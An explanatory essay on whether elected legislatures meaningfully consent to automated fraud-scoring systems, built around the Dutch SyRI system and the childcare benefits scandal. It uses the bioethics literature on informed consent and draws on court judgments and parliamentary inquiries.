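# Can legislatures meaningfully consent to automated systems they do not understand?

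## What does a legislature agree to when it authorises an automated system?

Governments use software to choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud, to set or stop payments, and to check travellers at borders. In a democracy the power to do this normally comes from a statute, so an elected assembly has voted for it, or should have. *Legislative consent* means a legislature's decision to let a public body use such a system. How meaningful that consent is depends on what the members knew when they voted, whether they could have refused, and whether they can still take the power back. Members vote on a legal text, and someone else designs the software that affects people, often after the vote.

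A legislature can authorise an automated system through a law that doesn't contain the system's rules. A Dutch bill from 2013 allowed the minister of social affairs to combine files from many public bodies and run "risk analyses" on them to find people who might be committing fraud, but it contained no rule by which a computer would select those people. It became the legal basis for SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication), a tool for detecting welfare fraud. The Senate's social affairs committee, on which 26 senators from twelve groups sat, finished examining the bill on 24 September 2013. Its final report, the Eerste Kamer's *Eindverslag van de vaste commissie voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2013), consists of a single sentence saying that the bill had given the committee no reason to make any remarks. The lower house had already passed the bill without debate,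 and the Senate then did the same, according to Wieringa (2023), in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*.

### From the bill to a name on a list

Several groups had helped shape the power before parliament saw it. A former project leader at the ministry told an inquiry of the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2023), that the work began in 2011. The cabinet had agreed to look hard at fraud, and municipalities and Divosa, the association of municipal social services managers, had asked in writing for more room to act. Officials wrote the proposal, and parliament voted it into an *authorising statute*, a law that gives a public body the power to use a system.

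The SyRI statute fixed the system's purpose, its output and some of the consequences, according to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Section 64 set the purpose, which was to combat misuse of public funds and benefits, tax and social security fraud, and breaches of labour law. Section 65 let the minister process data for risk analyses, which could produce a "risk report" on a person or company. An agency could use a report for two years, everyone who saw it had to keep it confidential, and the police and prosecutors could ask for a copy if their duties required it.

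Parliament left the government to make rules on much of the rest by order in council. Such rules are *delegated legislation*, detailed rules that a minister or executive body makes under a power in a statute, usually without a full vote in the legislature. The resulting decree set out which data the minister could use. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* counts 17 broad categories, ranging from work, tax and housing records to debts, education and health insurance.

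The decision rule was set at a still lower level. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*, a group of agencies chose a neighbourhood and supplied files about it, and the designers built a risk model by combining a set of indicators. The minister approved each project, but a private foundation, the Inlichtingenbureau, linked and analysed the files. OpenGlobalRights reports that neither the public nor the court that heard the case saw the model.

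An invented example makes it easier to see what gets decided at that level. Suppose a town has 1,000 people on benefits, 20 of whom are committing fraud. Officials write three conditions. Very low water use earns a person two points, a recent change of address earns one, and a second adult registered at the address earns one. The total is a *risk score*, which ranks people by their estimated likelihood of committing fraud. Because people wrote the conditions in advance, this is a *rule-based system*. Officials must also choose a *threshold*, the score above which an investigator visits a person.

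Suppose the system flags the 50 people who score above 2, and 10 of them are cheating. The other 40 are *false positives*, people the system flags although they have done nothing wrong. If officials lower the threshold to 1, the system flags 200 people, of whom 16 are cheating and 184 are not. The change catches six more cheats and sends investigators to 144 more innocent people. The term "risk analyses" covers both thresholds, so a member who voted for it authorised either one.

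The town might instead use a *learned model*, software that derives its decision rule from past data, in this case by finding which traits went together with fraud in the files of the town's past investigations. The model might well give weight to living in a particular district, simply because investigators used to visit more homes there. No official would have written that condition, and none could have told the assembly about it before the model was trained. A *self-learning system* also keeps changing its rule while in use, so even a description that was accurate on the day of the vote goes out of date.

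The Dutch statute did not limit SyRI to one technique or set a threshold for risk. The government called SyRI "a simple decision tree", meaning a series of yes-or-no questions, but Wieringa notes that the law would also have covered other techniques. The statute defined a risk report as a finding of "an increased risk", with no number and no indication of what the risk had to exceed.

At the end of this process, the minister passed one person's name to an agency as worth investigating. The name also went into a register, where the person could find it by asking, but nobody had a duty to tell them it was there.

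### What informed consent requires

Medicine has the most developed account of how someone can validly agree to something they do not fully understand. Few patients could explain their own surgery, yet their agreement matters a great deal.

Writers on informed consent usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept the list as a summary of what hospitals and courts ask for but reject it as a definition. A doctor who undergoes an operation she knows well can give informed consent even if nobody has disclosed anything. On their definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others.

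The answer depends mostly on what "authorises" means. Someone who authorises an act uses her own right or power to give another person the right to do it, and she takes on some of the responsibility for what that person then does. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal assents to it, in a way, but does not give permission for it. Faden and Beauchamp accept that authorisation can be broad, setting general guidelines, or narrow, covering one carefully described procedure.

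Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish this full sense of consent from effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her twin sister after long discussions with the transplant team, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. Carol has authorised the operation in every sense except the legal one. The Dutch vote seems closer to the reverse. The chambers followed their procedures and their consent was legally effective, but it is much less clear that the members authorised the scoring in the full sense.

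Another strand of the literature starts from the purpose of consent. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent sets aside, in a controlled way, a right or prohibition that would otherwise stand. They add that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in *Some limits of informed consent* that the wording still matters so much because people consent to a description of an action, and their consent does not automatically extend to everything that follows from that description. Some parents in the scandal at Alder Hey, a British hospital, had agreed to the removal of tissue and protested when they learned that this had included organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill holds that the parents were right as a matter of logic.

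Her modest remedy is to give people a limited amount of accurate information, let them get more whenever they want it, and let them withdraw. She argues that people who can get more information and can withdraw in effect hold a veto, and can tell for themselves that nobody is deceiving or coercing them.

### An assembly in the patient's place

All of this takes some adjusting before it fits a body that votes by majority on other people's affairs.

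Disclosure is the part of informed consent that applies most easily to legislatures, since a government already sends members a bill and its explanatory papers. It is harder to say how much those papers must contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three standards that courts have applied to doctors: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient would want to know. A ministry that tells members what ministries usually tell them meets only the first and most lenient. A reasonable member voting on fraud scoring would presumably want at least a rough idea of how many innocent people will be visited by investigators. According to the same entry, ignorance of side effects does not invalidate consent when science has not yet discovered them. That exception covers a learned model that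 nobody has trained yet, but not error rates that officials already have on file.

Understanding is harder to attribute to an assembly, because it has no single mind. A few specialists read the bill closely and their colleagues follow them. "Parliament understood the system" could therefore mean that everyone in the majority did, that the committee did, or only that any member who asked could have found out. Bioethicists have a similar disagreement about whether a patient must grasp the risks to validly consent, or whether a fair opportunity to grasp them is enough. The 2013 committee had an opportunity to understand the system, which would be enough only on the second view.

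A parliament is legally far freer than a patient, since it can rewrite a proposal as well as refuse it. Politically, though, members vote under party discipline, which is a form of control by others even if they accepted it when they stood for election. Existing practice adds to the pressure. The Hague court found that Dutch agencies ran 160 joint investigation projects between 2008 and 2014 and used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of them. A member who opposed the bill in 2013 would have been trying to take a method away from agencies that had already used it, which is harder than declining to give them a new one.

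The comparison with Alder Hey is also uncomfortably close when we look at what members agreed to. They agreed to "risk analyses". The term covered particular indicators and error rates, but it does not follow that members agreed to them. Medicine does tolerate some open-ended consent. Since 2018, federal rules in the United States have let people who give blood for one study authorise its use in future research without being asked each time. Printing the source code in the bill would not solve the problem, because O'Neill's warning about technical detail that overwhelms the patient applies at least as much to a legislator with forty other bills to read. A more workable approach is to ask which parts of the system members settled themselves in any given statute: the purpose, the data, the decision rule, the threshold or the consequence. In the SyRI case they settled the purpose and part of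 the consequence.

There is a respectable argument for this. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, told the Senate in its opinion on a later data-sharing bill that a statute cannot exclude every risk and that the legislature must be able to rely on the people who carry it out (Eerste Kamer, 2021). The opinion puts the professional skill of frontline staff ahead of further rules. If that is right, members are agreeing to an institution's judgement as much as to a system, and they need to know something about the institution.

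An assembly differs most from a patient in how it can withdraw consent. A patient can refuse further chemotherapy, and a research subject can leave a study at any point. A member who regrets a vote cannot take it back, and a legislature that regrets a statute has to assemble a new majority and pass another one while the system keeps running. O'Neill concedes that she cannot have her appendix put back in, and a new statute similarly cannot undo a fraud investigation that someone has already gone through.

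Finally, unlike patients, legislators agree to what happens to other people. One traditional reason for trusting patients to decide is that they care about their own welfare more than any doctor does, and that reason largely disappears when those voting are unlikely ever to appear in the data. Affected people cannot each be asked for consent because, as O'Neill points out, public policies have to be uniform for a whole population. Nobody can adjust the purity of the water supply to individual choice. Voters delegate such decisions to representatives, but a representative's vote does not waive the rights of a person the system flags. The Hague court struck down the SyRI legislation in 2020 for breaching the right to private life, although both chambers had approved it.

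### Three kinds of authority

The example so far has been a system that parliament voted on, but many systems never come to a vote. Dutch data linking has at different times had express authority, authority inferred from a general power, and no authority.

After 1 January 2014, a statute expressly provided for risk analyses, so members had voted on them, though how well they understood them is open to question. A decade earlier, officials had relied on a more general law on social assistance, which from 2004 obliged certain bodies to supply the information needed to carry it out. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the recorded living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, on the theory that an unusual figure might mean someone was not living as they had declared. Whether the duty to supply necessary information covers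 water meter readings is a matter of interpretation. Members had voted for a general duty, and officials later decided what it covered.

Government investigators used the Black Box, Waterproof's successor, to link files and develop risk profiles. According to Wieringa, the Dutch data protection authority objected that the Black Box had no legal basis, and this criticism helped bring about SyRI.

A parliament that knows about such a project and does nothing has not necessarily agreed to it. In medical ethics, a patient who holds out her arm when the nurse approaches with a needle consents without a word, because everyone involved knows what the gesture means. Critics of "presumed consent" object to inferring agreement from silence where no such convention exists. The hammer piece does rest on such a convention, since members know that the bill passes if nobody speaks. No comparable rule applies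 to their silence about a project that no one has put before them.

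## Did the Dutch parliament approve the childcare benefits algorithm?

No, the government never put the algorithm to a vote. Members voted in 2005 for the system of advance payments in which the algorithm later operated, and in late 2013 for a tougher law against benefit fraud. The tax authority had been using the algorithm for more than four months when the fraud bill reached parliament.

The algorithm was the risk classification model of the Benefits department (Dienst Toeslagen), the arm of the tax authority that pays allowances for childcare, rent and health insurance. It became notorious through the childcare benefits scandal. Between 2012 and 2018 the tax authority wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters and demanded tens of thousands of euros back from many of them, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). Two committees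 of the lower house investigated. The first published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The second, set up to find the causes, published its findings in *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and the law"; Tweede Kamer, 2024).

### The vote in 2005

The General Income-Dependent Schemes Act of 2005 set common rules for the allowances. Parents received childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate of that year's income. The tax authority later calculated their actual entitlement and reclaimed any overpayment.

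Members liked this because the money reached families quickly, but some saw the danger. André Rouvoet of the ChristenUnie told the House that later demands for repayment would be hardest on people with low incomes. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat, asked whether the tax authority could warn people early when they seemed to be receiving too much. Joop Wijn, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, replied that this was not his first priority and that reporting a change of income was the citizen's responsibility.

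The Council of State had said that a scheme on this scale needed a *hardship clause*, which lets officials depart from a rule when its result would be unreasonable for one person. The cabinet left the clause out, citing a warning from the Council for the Judiciary that it could lead to many appeals. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, the Council for the Judiciary had warned only about extra work for the courts and had not advised dropping the clause. Omtzigt drafted an amendment to add a general hardship clause to the act, but it never came to a vote. The House accepted a much narrower clause, for cases in which the test of a family's assets gave an unfair result.

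Nobody explicitly debated Article 26, on which officials later based their practice of reclaiming everything, but a Labour member, Saskia Noorman-den Uyl, asked whether the government would be more moderate in recovering money. Wijn promised to be flexible and to look carefully at what people could afford to pay. Labour still voted against the bill, the only party to do so. The House passed it on 10 February 2005 with about three-quarters of the votes, and the Senate passed it in June without a vote.

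Members therefore knowingly accepted advances, recovery and the lack of a general hardship clause. A state secretary had promised them that recovery would be lenient, but his promise did not bind his successors.

### A model finished in four days

The Benefits department was already selecting people for checks before it had the model. A rule that staff called "high allowance, high risk", borrowed from the supervision of value added tax, picked out anyone who received more than €20,000 a year in allowances. But the state reimburses the largest share of childcare costs for parents with the lowest incomes, so the rule mainly selected poor families. An internal memo of July 2010 gave an example of how to rank them by points. A foreign nationality added 10 points, a Nigerian or Dominican nationality 30, and being a single parent 5, while owning assets took 50 off.

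In 2012 the department wanted to check applications before it paid them. It asked three consultancies for ideas and chose Deloitte. Gerard Blankestijn, then the department's director, told the inquiry that he had wanted a self-learning model to identify applications with a higher risk of error or fraud. On 16 April 2013 his management team approved a pilot. Five days later a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria who did not live in the Netherlands were collecting Dutch allowances after a criminal organisation had arranged their registration. On 25 April senior officials decided to speed up the model. Staff developed it further, tested it and put it into use between 27 and 30 April. Paul Veringmeier, who led the team, told the inquiry that nobody had written a functional design or carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the privacy risks.

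The process had roughly four steps:

1. Experienced staff listed features that they associated with bad applications. For childcare benefit these included income, single parenthood and whether the applicant was Dutch. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. A number issued long after a person's birth usually means that the person immigrated, so this feature stood in for a migration background.
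2. Deloitte's software weighed all the features at once and turned them into a risk score.
3. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand.
4. Their verdicts, right or wrong, could go into a database for training the model again.

Nobody had tested in advance whether the model's features predicted anything. The department used the model to fight fraud, although it was designed to find mistakes and could not distinguish likely mistakes from likely fraud. The department also learned mostly about errors among the people it had chosen to check, and made no statistical correction for this. The inquiry describes a resulting loop in which officials kept selecting the same groups.

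The model probably never learned by itself. Deloitte warned in 2016 that the department was not training it regularly and that staff did not properly understand risk scores. The inquiry could not determine whether the model had been self-learning, because the finance ministry supplied only two training databases and some scorecards, with no record of the model's inputs or outputs. Although the committee could compel documents and question witnesses under oath, it could not reconstruct how the model had worked.

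Nationality entered the model as a yes-or-no feature, and not being Dutch raised the score. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, told the inquiry that the model distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. He objected that people need not be Dutch to receive the benefit, so the distinction had no objective justification. Bouwmeester writes, less precisely, that the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The department did keep second nationalities in its payment system, and fraud investigators searched on them.

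In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. It found that the department had used applicants' nationality in the model from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and in its search for organised fraud from at least January 2016 until February 2019. It called both practices discriminatory. It also found that the department had stored the second nationalities of Dutch citizens until June 2020, and that none of the three practices had a lawful basis. It is still unclear whether anyone meant to discriminate. The second committee did not investigate intentions, according to its written answers to questions from the House (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024).

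### Did any statute cover the model?

Officials thought they did not need a new law. Veringmeier told the inquiry that the department already had the data in its payment system and had always used it for supervision, so using it earlier still fitted the original purpose. This resembles the reasoning behind the water meter project of 2005, in which officials interpreted a general duty as covering a specific practice. The inquiry went through the passage of the 2005 and 2013 acts step by step, and for both acts it recorded no clause providing for the model and no member asking about it.

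The model had been running since the end of April 2013. The Act on Combating Fraud in Allowances and Taxation did not reach the House until 17 September that year, so Bouwmeester cannot be right that the act "paved the way" for the model.

The act made life harder for people whom the department distrusted. It gave officials thirteen weeks instead of eight to decide on an advance, and it denied advances to people whom the state had fined or convicted for benefit offences, and to their partners. Omtzigt asked what would happen to a partner who had done nothing wrong and needed childcare in order to work. Frans Weekers, by then the state secretary for finance, answered that this was bad luck. The Council of State had advised separating the bill from the annual tax package, because the pace of that package could prevent careful treatment of such drastic measures. Weekers declined, and the House's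 finance committee accepted his answer. The House passed the bill unanimously on 19 November, six months after its big debate on the Bulgarian fraud, and the Senate did the same on 17 December.

Still, parliament arguably wanted something like the model. On 10 May 2013 Weekers wrote to the House that his officials would check more applications before paying, especially from people the tax authority did not yet know. Four days later he said in debate that the good would suffer along with the bad, and most members responded by asking for stricter measures. In January 2014 he told them that the department could adjust certain "parameters" to filter out more excessive claims beforehand. I think these exchanges show that parliament at least supported the aim. But a member who had followed all of them would not have known that software was ranking applicants, or that it raised the scores of people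 who were not Dutch.

### From a score to a debt

When an application scored high, an official asked the parent for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and often stopped the benefit in the meantime. One mother told the inquiry that everything stopped at once, without a letter or a phone call. If the official found a flaw, the parent lost the whole allowance for the period, a practice known as the all-or-nothing approach. The Tweede Kamer answers list flaws that led to full recovery of the allowance, among them a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and an error in the hourly rate.

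For a time, staff had instructions to record "intent or gross negligence" against everyone who owed more than €3,000, without investigating further. Parents with that label lost their right to a personal repayment plan, and some then owed more each month than they earned. The department was supposed to decide objections within six weeks, but it sometimes took eighteen months.

The model influenced which applicants officials examined. According to figures the department supplied in 2019, 82.3% of applicants at the top of the selection had a family income below €20,000, against 7.3% of other applicants, and about 21% were not Dutch, against 4.5%. The inquiry lists these figures under the older €20,000 rule, and the rule and the model reinforced each other, so the figures do not isolate the model's effect. In 2021 the government argued that part of the pattern arose because low-income families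 receive the highest allowances, but it conceded that it could not rule out bias.

The debts were so large because of the all-or-nothing approach, which was older than the model. The first large recoveries date from 2008 to 2010. Many families also came under suspicion by another route, through a team that investigated childminding agencies. The case that exposed the scandal, which the National Ombudsman described in 2017, concerned 232 families. The department had stopped the benefits of an agency's customers as a group. Investigators used risk scores to supplement tips, so the two routes are hard to separate.

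Officials made matters worse through decisions that did not depend on the software. The department had promised to bring in €25 million a year by fighting fraud. When it fell short, it put another 2,000 recipients through intensive checks, using staff from the unit that handled objections.

The department would still have ruined families without the model, though perhaps not the same ones. If it had not taken an all-or-nothing approach, a high score would usually have led to an intrusive check and a corrected benefit amount. The model mainly added discrimination in who faced the checks and the all-or-nothing approach, and the missing records make it impossible to quantify that.

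### Did the law really forbid leniency?

For years the tax authority said it had no choice but to reclaim the full benefit. Eric Wiebes, a later state secretary, told the House in 2016 that the law required this and that neither he nor the authority could depart from the law. The highest administrative court in these cases, a division of the same Council of State that had recommended a hardship clause, backed this reading and overturned milder judgments by the Rotterdam district court.

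In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the tax authority did have discretion over how much to reclaim, and had to make sure that the consequences were not disproportionate to the purpose. Parliament had not changed the act in the meantime.

Scholars and committees disagree about how far parliament was to blame. *Unprecedented Injustice* blamed the legislature for rules that were "tough as nails" and could not do justice to individual circumstances. In support of that view, Bouwmeester notes that Dutch social security laws usually contain a hardship clause, so leaving it out of this act looks like a choice. Other legal scholars he cites argue that the act always left room for proportionality. The 2024 committee agreed with them because the court had reached the opposite result from the same text. But it also blamed the legislature for drafting the consequences so carelessly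 that a harsh reading was possible.

The second view seems legally stronger. Wijn's 2005 promise of flexible recovery also fits it better, since he could hardly have made that promise under an act that ruled it out. If the second view is right, members did not vote for the all-or-nothing approach in 2005.

Members of parliament did have chances to stop the practice. In 2010 the House adopted a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The social affairs minister replied that the tax authority was following the law, and the House did not raise the motion again in its next childcare debate. In 2016 it voted down a motion that would have limited repayments by parents in one fraud case to the contributions they had failed to make. By then members knew what the practice did to some families, even if they had never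 explicitly approved it.

### What the House heard about nationality

In spring 2018 Renske Leijten, a Socialist MP, asked the government whether the tax authority used algorithms that could leave people completely stuck because of a wrong risk assessment. The childcare benefits model had been in use for five years and still included nationality as a feature. The department removed nationality from the model that October.

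The wider public learned of a biased algorithm in November 2019. That December the department gave an advisory committee the figures on income and nationality described above, but the House did not receive them until 1 December 2021, after the cabinet had fallen. A week later, the government wrote that the department had not used the model in its investigations of childminding agencies. It corrected this in another letter in April 2022. The department had added risk scores to the assessments of a team that helped to start such investigations.

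Bouwmeester reports that the government also gave the House incomplete information about second nationality for a long time, which the broadcaster RTL revealed in 2021. Ministers routinely refused members' requests for documents on the grounds that the papers contained officials' "personal opinions on policy". Members could not have consented to the use of nationality, even tacitly, while the government was withholding the facts from them.

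### Parliament's judgement on itself

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, after the committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The report held parliament partly responsible as co-legislator and described an "overheated political demand to fight fraud".

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gave its opinion the same year. As Bouwmeester summarises it, the Commission noted that for a long time only a few members of parliament had taken significant action, and that Dutch judges tend to defer to parliament. It compared the scandal with one in Norway, where the welfare agency had wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments. It was also fairly positive about the Dutch state's willingness to correct its mistakes once they were known.

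The second committee was harsher about members, although it consisted entirely of members of the House. The official English summary of its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024), states that "Parliament has largely failed in its legislative and oversight role". The Dutch text attributes the failure to a majority, and the committee stressed that some members had gone against the majority. Most often, it found that members asked exactly the right question, accepted a reassuring answer and voted for the bill. Omtzigt's hardship amendment is one of its examples.

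Some of the causes were organisational. Five House committees dealt with different parts of the allowances, so few members saw the whole. Complaints did not reach them either. Diederik Samsom, who led the Labour group from 2012 to 2016, told the inquiry that he used to get an email about every crooked paving stone, but found nothing about the childcare cases when he searched his old messages in 2019. The Senate reviewed its own conduct in 2021 and concluded that it had not been aware of the problems.

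The 2024 committee made nineteen recommendations. It wanted the state to use risk models sparingly and openly, justify each selection, and always carry out some checks that do not depend on risk scores. It also recommended adding a general proportionality rule to administrative law and abolishing the allowance system. It asked members of parliament to take lawmaking more seriously and called for them to get better information and more support. In its answers of April 2024, the committee said several of these proposals built on reforms already under discussion. It added that compensation for the victims, which was outside its remit, was not going well and was causing much discontent and distrust.

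## What did lawmakers know about welfare fraud scoring when they allowed it?

The Dutch parliament never voted on the childcare benefits model, but SyRI did come before it, and many of the papers from that time are public. A member who read them in 2013 would have known what SyRI was for, which agencies could use it, roughly how the process ran, and that the Council of State thought the bill's central criterion too loose. The member could not have found out how the system decided that someone was a risk.

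### Passed by the gavel

The House adopted the SyRI bill, number 33579, on 12 September 2013 as a *hamerstuk*, or hammer piece, which the chair passes with a tap of the gavel because no member wants to debate it or call a vote. The official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013), shows that the House adopted it together with a bill implementing an EU directive on financial conglomerates. The Senate passed it the same way on 1 October, a week after its committee had reported no remarks. The Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013) lists it third of the four bills passed this way, after one on the use of Frisian in official business and the one on financial conglomerates, and before one on opening and closing state schools.

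Members may have read the bill even though it passed as a hammer piece, meaning without debate. The government had already explained it in writing, and members who were satisfied with that explanation had no reason to discuss it again in the chamber.

The bill was easy to overlook, though. The Eerste Kamer's *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (2013), the version that went to the Senate, changed many flows of data at once. It required the foreign ministry to tell the benefit agencies about Dutch citizens in foreign prisons, and energy companies, water companies and landlords to supply information those agencies needed. Only Article 65 dealt with SyRI. It ended with a list of eight subjects the government had to regulate by decree, including which data SyRI would use and how the minister would analyse them.

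### The warnings on file

The Council of State (Raad van State) had reviewed a draft in December 2012. The House received the Council's advice together with the minister's reply of March 2013, so members could read both before they let the bill through.

The Council first objected to the draft's purpose, which was to combat "misuse" in social security, labour law, tax and allowances, along with "related abuses". It called this broad and vague because the draft left unclear whether misuse had to be deliberate and whether a trivial offence counted (Raad van State, 2013). It concluded that such a general aim did not meet the legal requirement of a specific purpose for processing personal data.

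The Council also criticised "increased risk" of misuse as the test for reporting someone. It pointed out that a person might have two characteristics that statistically raise the chance of fraud and still be very unlikely to be committing any. In a footnote it added that the reports might cover a large group of people whose risk was only slightly higher than normal. Members therefore had a warning about false positives in plain Dutch, but no figures to go with it.

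Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, replaced "misuse" with "unlawful use" of public funds and provisions and deleted "related abuses." The Council had suggested that he either write a more precise criterion than "increased risk" or clarify the existing one with examples in the explanatory notes, and he added examples. He also refused to require an order in council for new agencies to join, since that procedure might take too long, and kept the power to admit them by ministerial regulation.

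The draft called the system SARI, for "system for anonymous risk indication", although its output was a report on a named person. After the Council commented on the name, the minister agreed that it did not match how the system worked, and the word "anonymous" was dropped.

In June 2012 the data protection authority had already advised the ministry not to submit the bill as it stood. It did not think the ministry had shown a pressing social need for looking into the private lives of people who might be innocent, and it wanted the law or a decree to specify which data agencies could share. This account comes from Mirjam Sabir, who led the work on the bill at the ministry and testified about it under oath ten years later (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). She recalled that the advice surprised her colleagues because their meeting with the authority had been so friendly.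 The ministry wrote a fuller justification and went ahead.

The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefit, was mostly supportive but warned about false positives. Sabir said the ministry had responded by requiring the UWV to investigate every signal itself. This protects innocent people from automatic penalties but not from being investigated.

The same month, the government's work and income inspectorate reported on how well data linking worked. It found that linking had helped uncover some fraud, but municipalities had sent back too little information for it to judge the real effect. Members of the inquiry asked Sabir whether the ministry had then looked into this further. It had not, and officials relied on figures from earlier projects. They also put a duty to report results into the bill, so the first proper evidence on whether SyRI worked would arrive after parliament had approved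 the bill.

When a member at the hearing asked Sabir to walk through SyRI's steps with a concrete example, she answered that this went too deep for her and that she was not fully familiar with how the system worked. She could explain in general how analysts found indicators, for example by noticing that companies with an unusually low wage bill for their number of staff broke the law more often. For the rest she had relied on colleagues. That is a normal division of labour in a ministry, and she was speaking a decade later about a bill with many other parts. But the members who considered the bill depended on papers from a ministry whose own project leader relied on others to understand the system.

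### The decree of 2014

The government set the details in a decree that took effect on 12 September 2014, exactly one year after the House passed the bill. Article 65 did not require the government to show parliament a draft first.

The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014) lists the 17 categories of data. Besides tax, work and debt records, they cover homes, cars, pensions, permits, fines, civic integration, and whether someone is required to look for a job and does so. According to the explanatory notes, housing data include records from utility companies, so officials could use water consumption as they had in 2005.

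Reviewing the draft decree, Raad van State (2014) wrote that one could hardly think of any personal data outside its list. It suspected that the list was meant to leave as much room as possible. Asscher replied that SyRI projects would have different themes and that it was undesirable to rule out data in advance. He did move the more precise definitions from the notes into the decree, as the Council had asked.

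The Council also found a mistake in what the government had told parliament about "special" personal data, such as information on race, religion, health or criminal offences, which Dutch law gave extra protection. While parliament was considering the bill, the government had assured members that Articles 64 and 65 gave no basis for using special data in SyRI. The Council found that four of the 17 categories consisted wholly or partly of such data. Asscher disputed some of this, arguing for instance that an administrative fine is not a criminal record, but conceded that the assurance had been "not entirely correct". Agencies could process criminal data in SyRI if they had lawfully obtained them from the police or the justice authorities.

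The incorrect answer matters more than the vagueness of the bill. A member can respond to a vague bill by asking questions or voting against it, but has no reason to keep asking after receiving a plain answer. The correction appeared in the government gazette on 22 September 2014, when the bill had been law for almost a year and the decree had been in force for ten days.

Members of the House started asking about the decree in October, after press reports about it. On the 16th, the clerk of the social affairs committee passed on its requests to the minister in *Verzoek om reactie op berichtgeving over het koppelen van data* (Weeber, 2014). The committee wanted a copy of the decree, an explanation of its practical effects on people, and a list of the changes the minister had made after the advice of the Council and the data protection authority. It hoped for an answer before a meeting on 5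 November. These were good questions, but the House could have made its approval depend on the answers a year earlier.

### Points and a cut-off

The decree defines a risk model's indicators as data that make a certain circumstance plausible. The notes give three examples: people on benefits who live together but are registered at different addresses, a person whose wealth rises explosively within a year, and a person on benefits who pays property tax on business premises. The minister set the models, in practice through an analysis unit at the ministry's inspectorate.

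In court, years after the vote, the State explained how these parts fitted together. The Hague District Court, in Dutch the Rechtbank Den Haag (2020), recorded the explanation in its judgment:

1. The Inlichtingenbureau, the foundation that linked the files, replaced names with codes and compared each record with the risk model.
2. Each indicator that applied to a person earned points, partly depending on how unusual it was. The less likely the indicator was to occur, the more points it earned.
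3. If the total fell below a cut-off that officials had fixed beforehand, nothing happened. If it did not, the foundation restored the person's name and sent the data to the inspectorate.
4. The inspectorate's analysis unit looked at each case, set aside hits that had an innocent explanation, and decided whom to report.

An unusual circumstance points to fraud only if it is more common among people who commit fraud than among everybody else. Scoring rarity alone would also give points to honest people in unusual circumstances. The State maintained that the inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had been confirmed in practice. The judges could not check these claims because neither the legislation nor the State's evidence showed how the model had been validated or the indicators confirmed.

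### "A simple decision tree"

In 2018 several civil society groups and two individuals sued the State. The groups argued that SyRI was a dragnet that used data mining, deep learning and big data. The State answered that SyRI merely compared existing facts with "a simple decision tree".

The Council of State had already reviewed both the bill and the decree when it cited SyRI, in a general opinion on digitalisation, as an example of the risks of linking data. The government replied that SyRI was neither a deep learning application nor a self-learning system, and that nobody used it to predict whether a person would commit an offence. If the Council could still be mistaken about the type of software, a member of parliament with the same papers could hardly have understood it better.

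The court found that it could not assess the State's description of SyRI. The State had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour, and had given the judges nothing else they could verify. The court called this a deliberate choice and noted that it matched the legislature's own approach to information about the system.

The court partly agreed with the groups about the law. The law's definition of a risk model did not exclude predictive analysis, deep learning or data mining, and officials could change the models or add new ones. But the court assumed, based on what ministers had told the House, that officials were not using such techniques at the time. Parliament and the court therefore both relied on the ministry's description, and nobody outside the government had inspected the model at either stage.

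The State won on several points. The court agreed that:

- the government should use new technology against fraud, and fraud was serious enough to create a pressing social need (the State's uncontested figures included €153 million a year in social security fraud);
- the State did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI was effective;
- the purpose in Article 64, as amended after the Council's criticism, was specific enough;
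- using risk profiles for supervision does not in itself violate the right to private life, and neither does choosing only "problem districts", as the State admitted it had done.

The state lost because the SyRI legislation lacked adequate safeguards. The agencies that wanted the data decided for themselves whether they needed them, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in finding fraud. People did not learn that SyRI had processed their data. Analysts removed false positives by hand, but their method was also secret, so the court did not accept this as sufficient protection. The court saw a real risk that SyRI would make connections based on poverty or a migration background, and it could not tell from the legislation whether anyone had dealt with that risk.

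The State also argued that the privacy impact assessment it carried out when preparing the legislation made a separate assessment for each project unnecessary. The court was not persuaded, because that assessment predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the judges had too little information to tell whether it met the new requirements. They also saw no good reason to skip assessments for individual projects, given that there had been only five since the law took effect.

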